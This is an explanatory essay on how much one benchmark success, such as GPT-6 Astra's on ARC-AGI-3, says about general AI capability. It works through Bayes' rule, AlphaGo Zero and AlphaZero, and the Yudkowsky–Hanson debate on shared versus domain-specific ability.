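# What one success on an unfamiliar hard task says about general AI capability

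## What the question asks and how evidence bears on it

In September 2026, OpenAI's AI model GPT-6 Astra solved most of a set of small puzzle games that came without instructions or a stated goal. The best models of March 2026 had scored below 1% on the same test, ARC-AGI-3. The test is a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models). The ARC Prize Foundation, which designed it, tried to make every game new to any machine that played it.

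People disagree about what success on an unfamiliar hard task shows about a model's general capability, meaning the level of performance to expect from it across many kinds of task, including untested ones. An unfamiliar task is one whose rules, type or solution the model did not meet in training, so far as anyone can check. Some people take success as a sign of high general capability, while others see it as one more skill, gained separately from the rest. Some care mainly about whether the model learned something new during the task, and some think the result adds no information because they already expected it from the trend. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% and 99.9% under two test set-ups and describes the result as meaningful progress towards generalization. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI (artificial general intelligence), which it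 defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It adds that the benchmark's games have deterministic rules and closed-ended goals and lack the complexity of the real world.

### Three beliefs that one result can change

A single test result can bear on several beliefs, and two people may agree about one while disagreeing about another. The first is about the tested model, such as how well Astra would draft contracts or plan a chemistry experiment. The second is about whether machines gain ability more or less as a whole or piece by piece as AI progresses. The third is about when systems far more capable than today's will arrive.

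An older case shows the difference between evidence about one system's generality and evidence about AI progress. In 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It played only Go, so its success gave no reason to expect it to do well in another field. Eliezer Yudkowsky nevertheless took it as evidence in his years-long argument with the economist Robin Hanson about how suddenly AI would gain capability. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he held that a narrow system can still inform us about the speed of capability gains and about how important and how general algorithms are. Whether or not he read the case correctly, this kind of inference is coherent, because it draws a conclusion about AI progress without assuming that the program could do anything else.

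Conversely, someone who is already certain that ability is shared across domains will learn a lot about Astra from the games but nothing about which account is right, because they had no doubt about that beforehand.

Forecast dates for more capable systems depend on other things, such as how much ability those systems would need and how quickly AI has been improving. A forecaster who expected a model like Astra in 2026 can raise their estimate of Astra's ability without changing any dates. One who expected no model to succeed at these games until 2030 has reason to move some dates earlier, even while doubting that Astra is good at much else.

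### Three things that people call general

The word "general" is also ambiguous, because people apply it to a training method, to a trained model and to a model's ability to learn on the spot.

A training method is general when developers can reuse it for many tasks. It may still produce a separate program for each task, such as one that plays Go and another that folds proteins, neither of which can do the other's work. A commenter in the forum thread *EY seems to have interpreted AlphaGo Zero as strong evidence* makes this distinction about Comprehensive AI Services, a picture of the future in which many specialised systems do the work. On the commenter's reading, that picture implies poor returns to building task-general systems, but not to building general AI building blocks, since it relies on very general ones. Evidence that a building block is powerful therefore does not show whether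 anyone will use it to build one system that does everything.

A single trained model that does many tasks is general in another way. Daniel Kokotajlo later commented on Yudkowsky's AlphaGo Zero essay that much the same could be said of GPT-2 and GPT-3, two of OpenAI's early language models. He wrote that a simple, standard architecture with a great deal of computing power beat all sorts of specialised algorithms without fine-tuning (extra training on the task in question). Astra is the current example. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims the best results anywhere in computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. These are the developer's own claims about its product, but they cover a far wider range of tasks than anyone would claim for a Go program.

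However, a model may handle forty kinds of task because its developers trained it for all forty. Another sense of generality is the ability to learn during a task, by working out from a little experience how something new behaves and then acting on it. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) uses this sense when it describes general intelligence as the ability to deal with problems that a system was not specifically designed or trained for. In its games, a player has to explore, guess the goal, infer the rules and plan accordingly. The score reflects how few actions the player needs compared with people, so a machine that finds the answer by a long blind search earns very little.

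Success in the games bears most directly on this last sense. Using it to predict performance on contracts or chemistry requires a further premise about how abilities in different domains are related.

### Shared ability and separate abilities

Two hypotheses mark the ends of the range of possible premises. The shared-ability model, S for short, is the hypothesis that success in different domains draws largely on one common ability, so that gains come together. The domain-by-domain model, D, is the hypothesis that a system gains competence in each domain largely separately, through data, training or tools for that domain. ("Model" here means a hypothesis about AI systems, and has nothing to do with the systems themselves.)

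At the S end of the range, a surprising success in one domain is a reason to expect success in many others. At the D end, it is a reason to ask what preparation the developers did, and it is almost no evidence about domains they didn't prepare for. *ARC-AGI-3*, written in the months before Astra, makes a claim near the D end. It describes current reasoning models as still dependent on task-specific training, and says their success in a domain depends on enough knowledge of the domain in the underlying model and an exact signal of whether an answer is correct.

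Most people can hold a view between these two extremes. Tasks that give quick feedback might draw on a shared ability while all other tasks draw on separate ones, or a common ability might account for half of the differences between models and special preparation for the other half. The extremes make the arithmetic easy to follow, and a view between them will give a result between theirs.

### Bayes' rule and a worked example

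Bayes' rule fixes how far a result should move belief from one hypothesis to another. Written for odds, with E standing for the result, it is

**P(S | E) / P(D | E) = P(S) / P(D) × P(E | S) / P(E | D)**

P(S) is the probability a person gives to S before the result, and P(S | E) is the probability the person should give it afterwards. P(E | S) is the probability of the result if S is true. The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is the probability of the result if S is true divided by its probability if D is true. The new odds are the old odds times this ratio. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives the rule in this general form and explains the ratio as a measure of how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than the other. The comparison is essential because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, evidence comes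 to support a hypothesis by undermining its competitors.

Suppose S and D are the only two hypotheses, and a model that is already strong at programming and mathematics is about to face an unfamiliar set of games. If S is true, the model's strength may well carry over, but the games are hard, so a reasonable person might put its chance of success at 30%. If D is true, the model will probably fail because it hasn't been prepared for the games, and 5% seems about right. These figures are invented for illustration. The person starts out undecided, giving each hypothesis a 50% chance of being true.

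The model succeeds. The likelihood ratio is 0.30 / 0.05 = 6, so the odds of S go from 1:1 to 6:1, and belief in S rises from 50% to 6/7, or about 86%.

If the model had failed, the ratio would have been 0.70 / 0.95, or about 0.74, and belief in S would have dropped to about 42%. The drop is much smaller than the rise because failure was the likely outcome under both hypotheses. Before the test, the overall probability of success was 17.5%, the average of 0.30 and 0.05, which gives the following balance.

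| Outcome | Probability beforehand | Belief in S afterwards | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.5% | 85.7% | 15% |
| Failure | 82.5% | 42.4% | 35% |
| Total | 100% | | 50% |

The products add up to the 50% at which the person began, and this is no accident of the numbers chosen. Yudkowsky named the principle in his essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*: the belief a person should expect to hold after seeing the evidence, averaged over the possible outcomes, must equal the belief held before. It follows in one line from the definition of conditional probability,

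**P(S) = P(E) × P(S | E) + P(not E) × P(S | not E)**

and it has older names as well, among them the law of total expectation, as LessWrong's reference entry on the principle notes. A small chance of a large move one way has to balance a large chance of a small move the other way. In the example, a 17.5% chance of gaining about 36 points offsets an 82.5% chance of losing between 7 and 8.

Yudkowsky illustrates the principle with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of women condemned as witches and described their accusers' reasoning in 1631. The accusers took a wicked life as proof of guilt, and a virtuous one too, since witches were thought to like appearing virtuous. A commentator on benchmarks can easily make the same mistake by attributing success in the games to shared ability when they would have blamed failure on a clumsy connection between the model and the game. If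 failure would not have lowered their belief in S, then by the equation, success cannot justify raising it. Writing predictions down before a test helps because afterwards only one outcome is known, and nobody can easily check how a person would have interpreted the other.

Success in the games can change both a person's belief in S and their expectations of the model on other tasks, and those expectations can change even when the belief in S does not. Suppose that before the games everyone gave the model a 20% chance of passing a certain hard law test, and that success in the games would raise this to 50% if S is true and leave it unchanged if D is true. A person certain of S goes from 20% to 50%, and a person certain of D stays at 20%. The undecided person, who now gives S an 86% chance, goes to about 46%. Only the undecided person has changed any opinion about how AI progresses.

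### Where the probabilities come from

The rule is mathematically beyond dispute, but the numbers that go into it are not. Some statisticians and philosophers, including the biostatistician Richard Royall, want to report evidence through likelihood ratios alone, because they consider likelihoods better known and more objective than anyone's starting beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Bayes' theorem describes this position but notes that hypotheses relatively rarely strictly imply a definite probability for the data. Nobody has measured the chance of success under S or D the way a medical test's false-alarm rate is measured. A defender of D who thinks that training data is full of game-like material might put the chance of success under D at 0.20, which cuts the likelihood ratio to 1.5 and leaves belief in S at 60%. A critic of D who puts it at 0.01 gets a ratio of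 30 and a belief of 97%.

Starting from even odds is also a choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes an ongoing disagreement between subjective Bayesians, who permit any coherent starting beliefs, and objective Bayesians, who ask for roughly even ones unless there is a reason for something else. With the original ratio of 6, a person who began at 10% for S should end at 40%, which is a large change, but D is still more likely.

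Someone who suspects a scoring fault may be only 80% sure that the model succeeded. The usual remedy is the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's rule, which averages the estimates for success and failure, weighted by how likely each is. Here that gives 0.8 × 85.7% + 0.2 × 42.4%, or about 77%. Doubt about the result moves the estimate only part of the way back to its starting point.

The strength of the evidence also depends heavily on which event a person treats as the evidence. "This model solved these games", with the games named in advance, is far stronger evidence than "some hard benchmark was solved this year". If the chance of success under D is 5% on each of 20 separate benchmarks, and the results are independent, the chance of at least one success is about 64%. Even if at least one success were certain under S, the likelihood ratio could not exceed 1.6, and an undecided person should then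 give S a probability of no more than 61%. Anyone who hears of a success because successes make the news, and hears nothing of the other 19 attempts, is in roughly this situation.

### Surprise and the power to discriminate

Surprise is a poor guide to how far a result should move belief between S and D. A result with a 1% probability under both hypotheses is very surprising to everybody, but its likelihood ratio is 1, so an undecided person should stay undecided. *Bayesian Epistemology* explains that under conditionalization, the standard rule for updating on evidence, the ratio of belief between two possibilities should not change when the evidence fits both equally well.

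| Probability if S | Probability if D | Overall probability | Likelihood ratio | Belief in S, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1% | 1 | 50% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.55% | 10 | 91% |
| 30% | 5% | 17.5% | 6 | 86% |
| 60% | 10% | 35% | 6 | 86% |
| 95% | 90% | 92.5% | 1.06 | 51% |

In both rows with a ratio of 6, success raises an undecided person's belief in S to 86%, even though one success was twice as probable beforehand as the other, and so less surprising. A failure would have lowered that belief to about 31% with chances of 60% and 10%, but only to 42% in the original example.

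The entry on Bayes' theorem explains that improbable evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly only if its probability under that hypothesis stays fixed. Einstein's general theory of relativity meets this condition because it entails that the Sun bends light. Arthur Eddington's expeditions observed the bending during the eclipse of 1919, and physicists, who had not expected it, counted the observation as strong confirmation. *Bayesian Epistemology* uses the case to show that a more surprising result should raise belief in the theory that predicted it by more. But the result was certain under Einstein's theory, so all of the surprise had to come from the alternatives. S entails no particular success, and it gave this one a probability of only 30%, so a believer in S should have been fairly surprised too.

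Philosophers disagree about what surprise is. Improbability alone cannot be enough, because the exact series of several thousand moves that Astra made was extremely improbable under any hypothesis, and the series as such astonished nobody. Harker's *A Surprise for Horwich* (2012) reports Paul Horwich's proposal that an event is surprising if it is improbable and would be more probable under some alternative assumption that is not itself extremely improbable. Harker objects that this misses important features of surprises and offers another definition. Even if he is right about the word, Horwich's condition is useful because it directs attention to hypotheses that nobody had considered.

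Suppose a person gives S and D 45% each and keeps 10% for a third account, such as hidden preparation for the games, under which the result had a probability of 50%. If S and D both gave the result a probability of 1%, seeing it should cut each of them from 45% to about 8% and raise the third account to about 85%. S and D would still be equally likely. If S had given the result 2% instead, S would fall to about 14% and D to about 7%. The evidence would then count against both while favouring S over D by two to one. Skillful Reasoning's *Probabilistic Models of Evidence* points out this possibility in general terms. Someone who compared only S and D would conclude in favour of S, even though the result had made S much less likely than before.

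## The view that ability is shared across domains

The shared-ability model had defenders long before Astra. One of their best-known arguments began with AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, and later versions draw on language models and the human brain. How strongly AlphaGo Zero supports the argument depends on what it had to learn for itself and what its makers supplied.

### What AlphaGo Zero started with

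In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 by 19 grid. An earlier DeepMind program, AlphaGo Lee, beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. It first learned to predict the moves of human experts, and it relied on handcrafted features, which describe a position in terms its engineers thought useful for Go. AlphaGo Zero used neither human games nor handcrafted features. It started with random moves, and its only input was the stones on the board and the positions leading up to them.

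AlphaGo Zero's makers still supplied a good deal. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) lists what would have to be replaced for the program to learn a different game. The program had the exact rules, so it could work out without error where any series of moves would lead and who had won at the end. The input to its neural network had the shape of the board, and its training made use of the fact that a Go position keeps its value when rotated or reflected. The program also used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations of a game and concentrates on the promising ones.

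### How self-play training works

AlphaGo Zero learned by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task and training adjusts it towards whatever earned reward. The only reward was for winning. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move, written **p**, and an estimate v of the final result, where +1 is a win and −1 is a loss.

1. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might go on. Each one follows moves that have done well so far, or that the network rates highly and the search has seldom tried, until it reaches a new position. The network evaluates that position.
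2. The program counts how often the search chose each move and converts the counts into a second set of probabilities, **π**. These usually favour much stronger moves than **p** does. The program uses them to choose its move.
3. The game goes on to its end, and the rules determine the winner, z.
4. Training adjusts the network so that, for the positions it has played, **p** comes closer to **π** and v comes closer to z.
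5. The new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over and generates the next batch of games.

Step 4 minimises the quantity

**l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²**

The first term grows when the network predicts the game's winner poorly, and the second grows when it gives a low probability to moves the search ranked highly. The third keeps the network's parameters, θ, small so that it doesn't fit only the games it was trained on. Search improves on the network's first guess, the network learns to make the improved guess directly, and the next search starts from the improved network.

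### Results against earlier versions

AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0, using four of Google's specialised chips against its opponent's 48. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days and 29 million games. This version won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

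| Player | Human games in training | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | No | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | No | 3,055 |

A gap of 200 Elo points means the stronger player should win about 75% of the time. Master used the same kind of network and the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and kept the handcrafted features. It still gained 1,119 of the 1,446 points that separate AlphaGo Lee from AlphaGo Zero. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from a better network design and a better algorithm, rather than from doing without human knowledge.

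Another experiment by Silver and colleagues supports this, at least within a single game. Replacing AlphaGo Lee's type of network with one from image recognition added over 600 points. Merging the separate networks for choosing moves and judging positions added around 600 more. The researchers attribute the second gain partly to efficiency, but mainly to the common representation that a network develops when it has to do both jobs.

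Self-play also produced a stronger player than training on human games. An identical network trained on human games was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within a day. Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) quotes the computer scientist Satinder Singh, who took the result to suggest that systems based on reinforcement learning can far outperform those that rely on human expertise. However, without search the network's rating fell by more than 2,000 points, to below that of AlphaGo Fan, the 2015 version. Much of the program's strength depended on simulating the future exactly, which few tasks outside games allow.

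### Yudkowsky's argument

In the essay MIRI published in October 2017, Yudkowsky contrasted the result with what he understood Hanson to expect. He took Hanson to believe that architecture mattered less than accumulated knowledge about each domain and special-purpose components, which many companies would develop and supply to one another. On this view, progress would be slow and come one domain at a time, and no single laboratory would get far ahead.

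Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo Zero did not fit Hanson's expectations. It had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better as a result. It was simpler than its predecessors, and one laboratory had built it without a market of component suppliers. Go programs had also improved quickly, going in about two years from nowhere near beating a professional to far beyond any human. He concluded that the result favoured his view that a good general architecture can do much of what Hanson expected from accumulated knowledge and specialised parts.

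He conceded that "AlphaGo clearly isn't a general AI". But he argued that if even a fully general system would have to gain its abilities slowly and separately, a system without human generality should not have been able to do this. He also admitted that he had not predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its progress. That admission does not refute his argument, since the result may have been even less probable on Hanson's view. Hanson disputed this reading of the evidence.

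One objection is that Go is a closed system. A program can generate any number of Go games, each with a correct verdict at the end, but it cannot do the same with business plans. Yudkowsky anticipated this objection and replied that humans had needed centuries to learn Go even though it is closed. He added that anyone who fell back on the objection was newly assuming that the wider world contains vital knowledge that AI cannot absorb quickly. He wanted people to write that assumption down and watch for evidence against it. A commenter on the MIRI essay answered that most of what people know comes from other people. The commenter argued that neither a person nor a general AI could deduce facts about China without having been there or heard about it, whereas the board and rules of Go contain everything there is to know about the game.

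I think the commenter is right about knowledge, but the point limits Yudkowsky's argument without refuting it.

 Machines might absorb written knowledge quickly too, as language models later did.

### One algorithm and three sets of weights

DeepMind hoped its techniques would be useful beyond Go. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, named protein folding, energy use and the search for new materials as structured problems to which similar techniques might apply. The first test of breadth was chess, which is much more like Go than those problems are. Commenting on the MIRI essay, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Go suited the method because it has fixed rules, no hidden information, no chance and a clear winner. He expected the method to work on chess with almost no changes. Another commenter doubted it, because chess rewards fast calculation and a simple count of the pieces tells a player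 much of what they need to know.

In December 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaZero, which used one algorithm for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). The settings were the same for all three games, except for a noise level scaled to the number of legal moves. The researchers also dropped rotations and reflections of the board, which don't preserve the rules of chess.

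| Game | Opponent | Training time to overtake a reference program | Wins, draws and losses in 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 4 hours | 28, 72, 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | Under 2 hours | 90, 2, 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero (3 days) | 8 hours (AlphaGo Lee) | 60, 0, 40 |

Training was fast partly because 5,000 chips generated the practice games. The commenter who had doubted the method called the work impressive but estimated that AlphaZero had roughly 5,000 times Stockfish's processing power in the chess match. He calculated, crudely by his own admission, that giving Stockfish that much extra power might have produced a similar advantage. His estimate weakens the claim that neural networks are the best way to play chess, but one method still learned three games from scratch.

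AlphaZero's success in chess, shogi and Go is good evidence for a general method but very little evidence for a shared ability. Silver and colleagues trained a separate instance of AlphaZero for each game, each with its own weights, the numbers in a network that training adjusts. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well. Competence in the trained systems was therefore as separate as the domain-by-domain model predicts. The three games are also similar, since all are two-player contests with complete information and exact rules.

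The result still matters for the wider debate because it shows how quickly separate skills can be trained. A laboratory that can train a superhuman player of any such game within a day has something close to general ability over that family of games, even though no single network has it. Whether this extends to medicine or law depends on finding substitutes for the simulator and the clear outcome that games provide.

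### The parallel with GPT-2 and GPT-3

Unlike AlphaZero, language models handle many kinds of task with a single set of weights. In his comment on the MIRI essay, Kokotajlo compared GPT-2 and GPT-3 with AlphaGo Zero and noted that the GPT models had become substantially better within a year just by becoming bigger, with no sign of diminishing returns. He was less sure that one project was far ahead of the rest. GPT-3 did not beat the best specialised systems on many tasks, but it had the advantage of doing a whole collection of them without extra training. A year later, he judged that GPT-3 had been one or two years ahead of its competitors.

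The parallel holds for architecture but not for human knowledge, because AlphaGo Zero used no human games, whereas GPT-3 learned from an enormous quantity of human writing. GPT-3 therefore supports Yudkowsky's claim that a simple, uniform system can beat specialised ones, but not his claim that accumulated human knowledge is dispensable. A defender of the domain-by-domain model can add that the writing covered all the domains in question, so GPT-3's breadth may reflect the breadth of its data.

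Some observers gave more weight to the range of successes than to any single one. In *Quickies* (December 2017), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that a decade earlier it had been far from obvious that known methods, with faster computers and more data, would work so well on such a wide variety of problems. He gave learning Go without human games as one example and said that intellectual honesty required him to change his view. He added that he did not know how much more of human thinking machines could reproduce with more computing power.

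### A common core of capability

In a 2021 written exchange with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky gave a deeper reason to expect abilities to develop together. He argued that different problems have more in common than they appear to, because solving them means searching for actions or ideas that lead to a good result. People prove theorems using thinking that once served for chipping handaxes and dealing with one another. They can design cars even though the brain has a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex". He compared this to training a system to drive red cars, which would also make it able to drive blue ones, whether or not anyone wanted that.

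The analogy makes the claim clear but assumes the point in dispute. Everyone agrees that a car's colour is irrelevant to driving it, but whether puzzle games and contract law differ just as superficially is an empirical question. Correlations among test scores are one source of evidence.

Ngo accepted that GPT-3 favoured Yudkowsky's view over Hanson's, but he also saw it as some evidence against Yudkowsky, because it could do a range of reasoning tasks without being much of a goal-pursuing agent. Yudkowsky regarded GPT-3 as a mass of shallow memorised patterns and doubted that just enlarging it would lead to AGI. Ngo thought that memorising patterns and general intelligence lay on a continuous spectrum, because a system that memorises more and more patterns must begin to understand them more abstractly.

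Yudkowsky and Ngo also disagreed about the human case. Yudkowsky thinks a better brain architecture explains much of the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Ngo came to give more weight to a sharp cultural shift, which would not recur when people train AI. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, he wrote that Yudkowsky had no compelling alternative explanation of the key cognitive differences. Peter McCluskey had made a related point in a comment on the MIRI essay, citing Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*. Three-year-old children score slightly worse than chimpanzees of the same age on most parts of tests resembling IQ tests, and do better only at social learning. McCluskey asked why, if humans have a superior general intelligence, it is so hard to see at that age. One possible answer is that human brains mature slowly, but the comparison still makes the human case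 less clear-cut.

Even someone who accepts a common core has to decide whether a given task requires it. Yudkowsky told Ngo that GPT-3 had been evidence both that AI was advancing faster than he had expected and that the task needed shallower thinking than he had expected. Suppose a person gives a model a 10% chance of having the core and is 70% sure that a set of games requires it. A model with the core would certainly succeed. A model without it would succeed half the time if the games do not require the core, and never if they do. If the model succeeds, and the two starting beliefs are independent, the person should now give a 43% chance that the model has the core and a 30% chance that the games require it. If the person had started out 95% sure that the games require the core, the chance that the model has it would be 82%.

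An argument from a single success needs a good reason, given in advance, to think that no shallow method could do the task. People have often been wrong about this. Many thought that Go required deeper thought than chess. Ngo predicted in 2021 that mathematics would turn out like Go. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but their scores alone cannot show whether the thinking was deep or shallow.

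### Whether deep learning contradicted both sides

Some critics deny that these successes favoured Yudkowsky. In a later online discussion, one argued that the success of deep learning was mostly unrelated to Yudkowsky's dispute with Hanson and contradicted what both had expected. The critic thought the idea that intelligence has a secret ingredient had become less plausible over time. Computers, the critic said, had usually moved fairly smoothly through the range of human ability, whereas Yudkowsky had expected the step from an unintelligent person to Einstein to be tiny.

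A defender of Yudkowsky replied that his case had rested on two narrower claims: that relatively simple algorithms can improve on human brains without a huge library of components from across the economy, and that general intelligence is not a bundle of separate modules for separate domains. The defender said that AlphaGo and its successors supported these claims as far as board games can.

The reply supports the claim about components, but it supports the claim about modules much less, because AlphaZero's three networks shared only a design and a training procedure. Yudkowsky partly conceded the critics' point. He told Ngo that GPT-3 was some evidence for the view of Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, who had more or less predicted GPT-3 in advance, but not enough to persuade him that a much larger GPT would match human performance.

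### Byrnes and the missing core

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that nobody has yet discovered. His evidence is the human cortex rather than the success of language models. He describes the cortex as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings. With one brain design, which has evolved little since our common ancestor with chimpanzees, humans invented farming, science and rockets, none of which had any straightforward connection to life on the savannah. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours, without anyone running a research project first. Byrnes expects a future AI design to learn new jobs in the same way.

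He thinks current language models lack this core, and that developers make up for it with huge amounts of computing power and research effort. Someone who agrees with him could accept that Astra's success in the games was real and still attribute it to that computing power and effort. Ability would then be shared across domains in people and in some future AI, but a current model's success in one domain would be weak evidence about its ability in others.

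A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* replied that language models also have a simple core, one that a 30-page guide could convey, and that the brain seems far more complex than the models. If so, simplicity does not distinguish brains from language models, and the case for a missing core has to rest on what the models cannot do. Byrnes's example is founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human intervention. He predicts that language models will never do this, even with better training and supporting software.

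## The view that ability is gained domain by domain

In his reply to Yudkowsky's essay on AlphaGo Zero, Hanson agreed that AI often makes fast progress in narrow fields. But he argued that one capable program built around one simple tool is not much evidence about how a system with broad abilities would have to work. The same objection applies to a language model that succeeds at one unfamiliar task.

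### Hanson's reply to the AlphaGo Zero argument

Computer science has produced many simple, general tools that outperform people at particular jobs. Hanson's examples were sorting lists and linear regression, a statistical method that predicts one quantity from others. Both are useful in many fields, but they have not brought anyone close to a machine that can do most human work. Hanson counted AlphaGo Zero as one more tool of this kind. He expected more to follow and doubted that this was the last one needed to build such a machine.

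Most software solves problems by combining simple tools in complicated ways, and its builders struggle more with the complexity than with finding the right few tools. Hanson therefore argued that the best evidence of how complex a broad system must be is the complexity of existing broad systems, arguably including the human brain. He suggested studying the strongest and broadest AI systems available until truly broad ones existed, and a program that plays one board game is a poor sample of those available systems.

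One commenter objected that AlphaGo Zero was more than another tool added to the stock, because its learning method had replaced part of the complicated machinery of earlier game programs. Another pointed out that the same techniques had succeeded in image recognition and Atari video games, and saw AlphaGo Zero as a third or fourth data point in a pattern. Hanson compared the result to a big terrorist attack. The attack alone is evidence that attacks are getting worse, but every quiet day before it was weak evidence of the opposite, and over the whole period the evidence may cancel out. The comparison holds only if big advances in AI are about as frequent as he expected.

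A more plausible version of the domain-by-domain view is that a mind has many small abilities and uses several of them for each job. Few people hold the extreme version, in which every job needs its own part of the mind. One participant in the exchange compared the mind to a toolbox, where each tool does one small operation and every piece of furniture takes several tools to build. On this view, a surprising success on one task should come with improvement on other tasks to the extent that they need the same abilities. A model that has learned to infer hidden rules from a few experiments might then be better at finding faults in software but no better at drafting contracts.

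Language models have since become the broadest AI systems, so by Hanson's standard they are now the systems to examine. What they show depends on whether one looks for complexity in the training program or in the trained weights. The program is fairly simple, but the weights hold an enormous amount of detail absorbed from text. A commenter on Hanson's reply had anticipated this difficulty, arguing that if training data is ignored, one could call an interpreter (software that runs other programs) the whole program and treat the real program as its data. The commenter added that the simplest data comes from self-play. AlphaGo Zero, which learned from self-play, is therefore simple in both design and data, while GPT-3 is simple only in design.

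### The tests Hanson proposed

Much of Hanson's dispute with Yudkowsky concerned "lumpiness", which Bergal (2019), who interviewed Hanson for the research group AI Impacts, explains as the extent to which progress comes from a few big improvements rather than many small ones. In another post about Go programs, Hanson wrote that a formal dataset of software projects and innovations would persuade a sceptic like him that AI is unusual if it showed that some group of AI programs stands out for its economic scope, its generality and the lumpiness of its gains. Researchers could then use the statistics to estimate the chance that one small team could gain a large share of the world's AI capability.

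Nobody appears to have published such a dataset. It would probably be hard to build, partly because firms keep the cost and value of their projects private and people would disagree about how general a given innovation is.

Yudkowsky later asked what could change Hanson's mind "short of the world actually ending". Hanson answered in *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* that two big lumps in a row would be stronger evidence than one. Some people might count GPT-3 as the second, but he gave no way to measure a lump's size. He also proposed a test using citations. Dividing each paper's citations by the average for its field and year gives nearly the same distribution in most fields. Hanson reasoned that a field with lumpier progress should have a more unequal distribution, and he predicted that machine learning would look ordinary. He acknowledged that if citations reflect only a paper's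 rank within its field, the distributions will match however lumpy progress is, but he thought this unlikely.

These tests are more relevant to whether one firm could get far ahead of all the others than to whether a model that is good at games will be good at law, because a big advance can be confined to one field and many small advances can add up to a broad model. Only the dataset's measure of generality comes close to addressing whether ability in one field carries over to another.

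The retrospective *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reviewed predictions from the pair's 2008 to 2013 exchanges that later events had tested, and judged that Hanson had probably done a little better. Hanson was wrong to think Cyc, a project to build an AI from facts that people enter by hand, was promising, since language models have far surpassed it. He was right that AI designs would converge and that improvements would spread easily between projects. For example, a better version of the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, would help with speech and images as well as text.

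On the question of shared ability, these verdicts favour Hanson's side less than the overall score suggests. Cyc was a very pure attempt to gain ability by accumulating knowledge piece by piece, and it failed. The convergence on one network design shows that some building blocks are extremely general. But neither fact shows that a trained model's skills rise together.

### Chess and narrow methods

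Chess is an older case of people misjudging what a task requires. In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. It used hundreds of specialized chess chips to examine more than 100 million positions a second, and it scored the positions by rules its engineers had worked out for the game.

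The expectation was reasonable in 1958, because people who play chess well rely on foresight, memory and judgement, and nobody had yet shown that a machine could play well without most of them. But it rested on the mistaken assumption that a machine would have to play the way people do.

A task discriminates between the shared-ability model (S) and the domain-by-domain model (D) only to the extent that narrow methods cannot solve it. Suppose a system can succeed in two ways. If S is true, a shared ability solves the task with probability a. Whichever hypothesis is true, there is also a probability n that a narrow method exists and that the developers have supplied it, knowingly or not. If the two routes are independent, the likelihood ratio for a success is

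**P(E | S) / P(E | D) = (a + n − an) / n = 1 + a(1 − n) / n**

With a at 30%, an undecided person should respond to a success as follows.

| Chance that a narrow method succeeds (n) | Likelihood ratio | Belief in S, from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30.7 | 97% |
| 5% | 6.7 | 87% |
| 20% | 2.2 | 69% |
| 50% | 1.3 | 57% |
| 90% | 1.03 | 51% |

Even if a shared ability were certain to solve the task, the ratio could not exceed 1/n. The formula does not include how hard the task is for people. Someone in 1958 who put n at 1% for chess would have been 97% sure of S on hearing only that a machine had won. They would have done the arithmetic correctly, but with an estimate of n that was far too low.

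Deep Blue's engineers could also explain how it won. Once an observer knows it won by the narrow route, the ratio drops to about 1, because that route was equally available under both hypotheses. Nobody can tell by inspecting a large neural network which route it took, so estimates of n for a language model depend mostly on what its developers trained it to do.

The chess precedent is a good reason to set n higher than seems intuitive. But n has to be low for at least some tasks, or no success could ever count against the domain-by-domain model.

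### Drexler's account of AI as services

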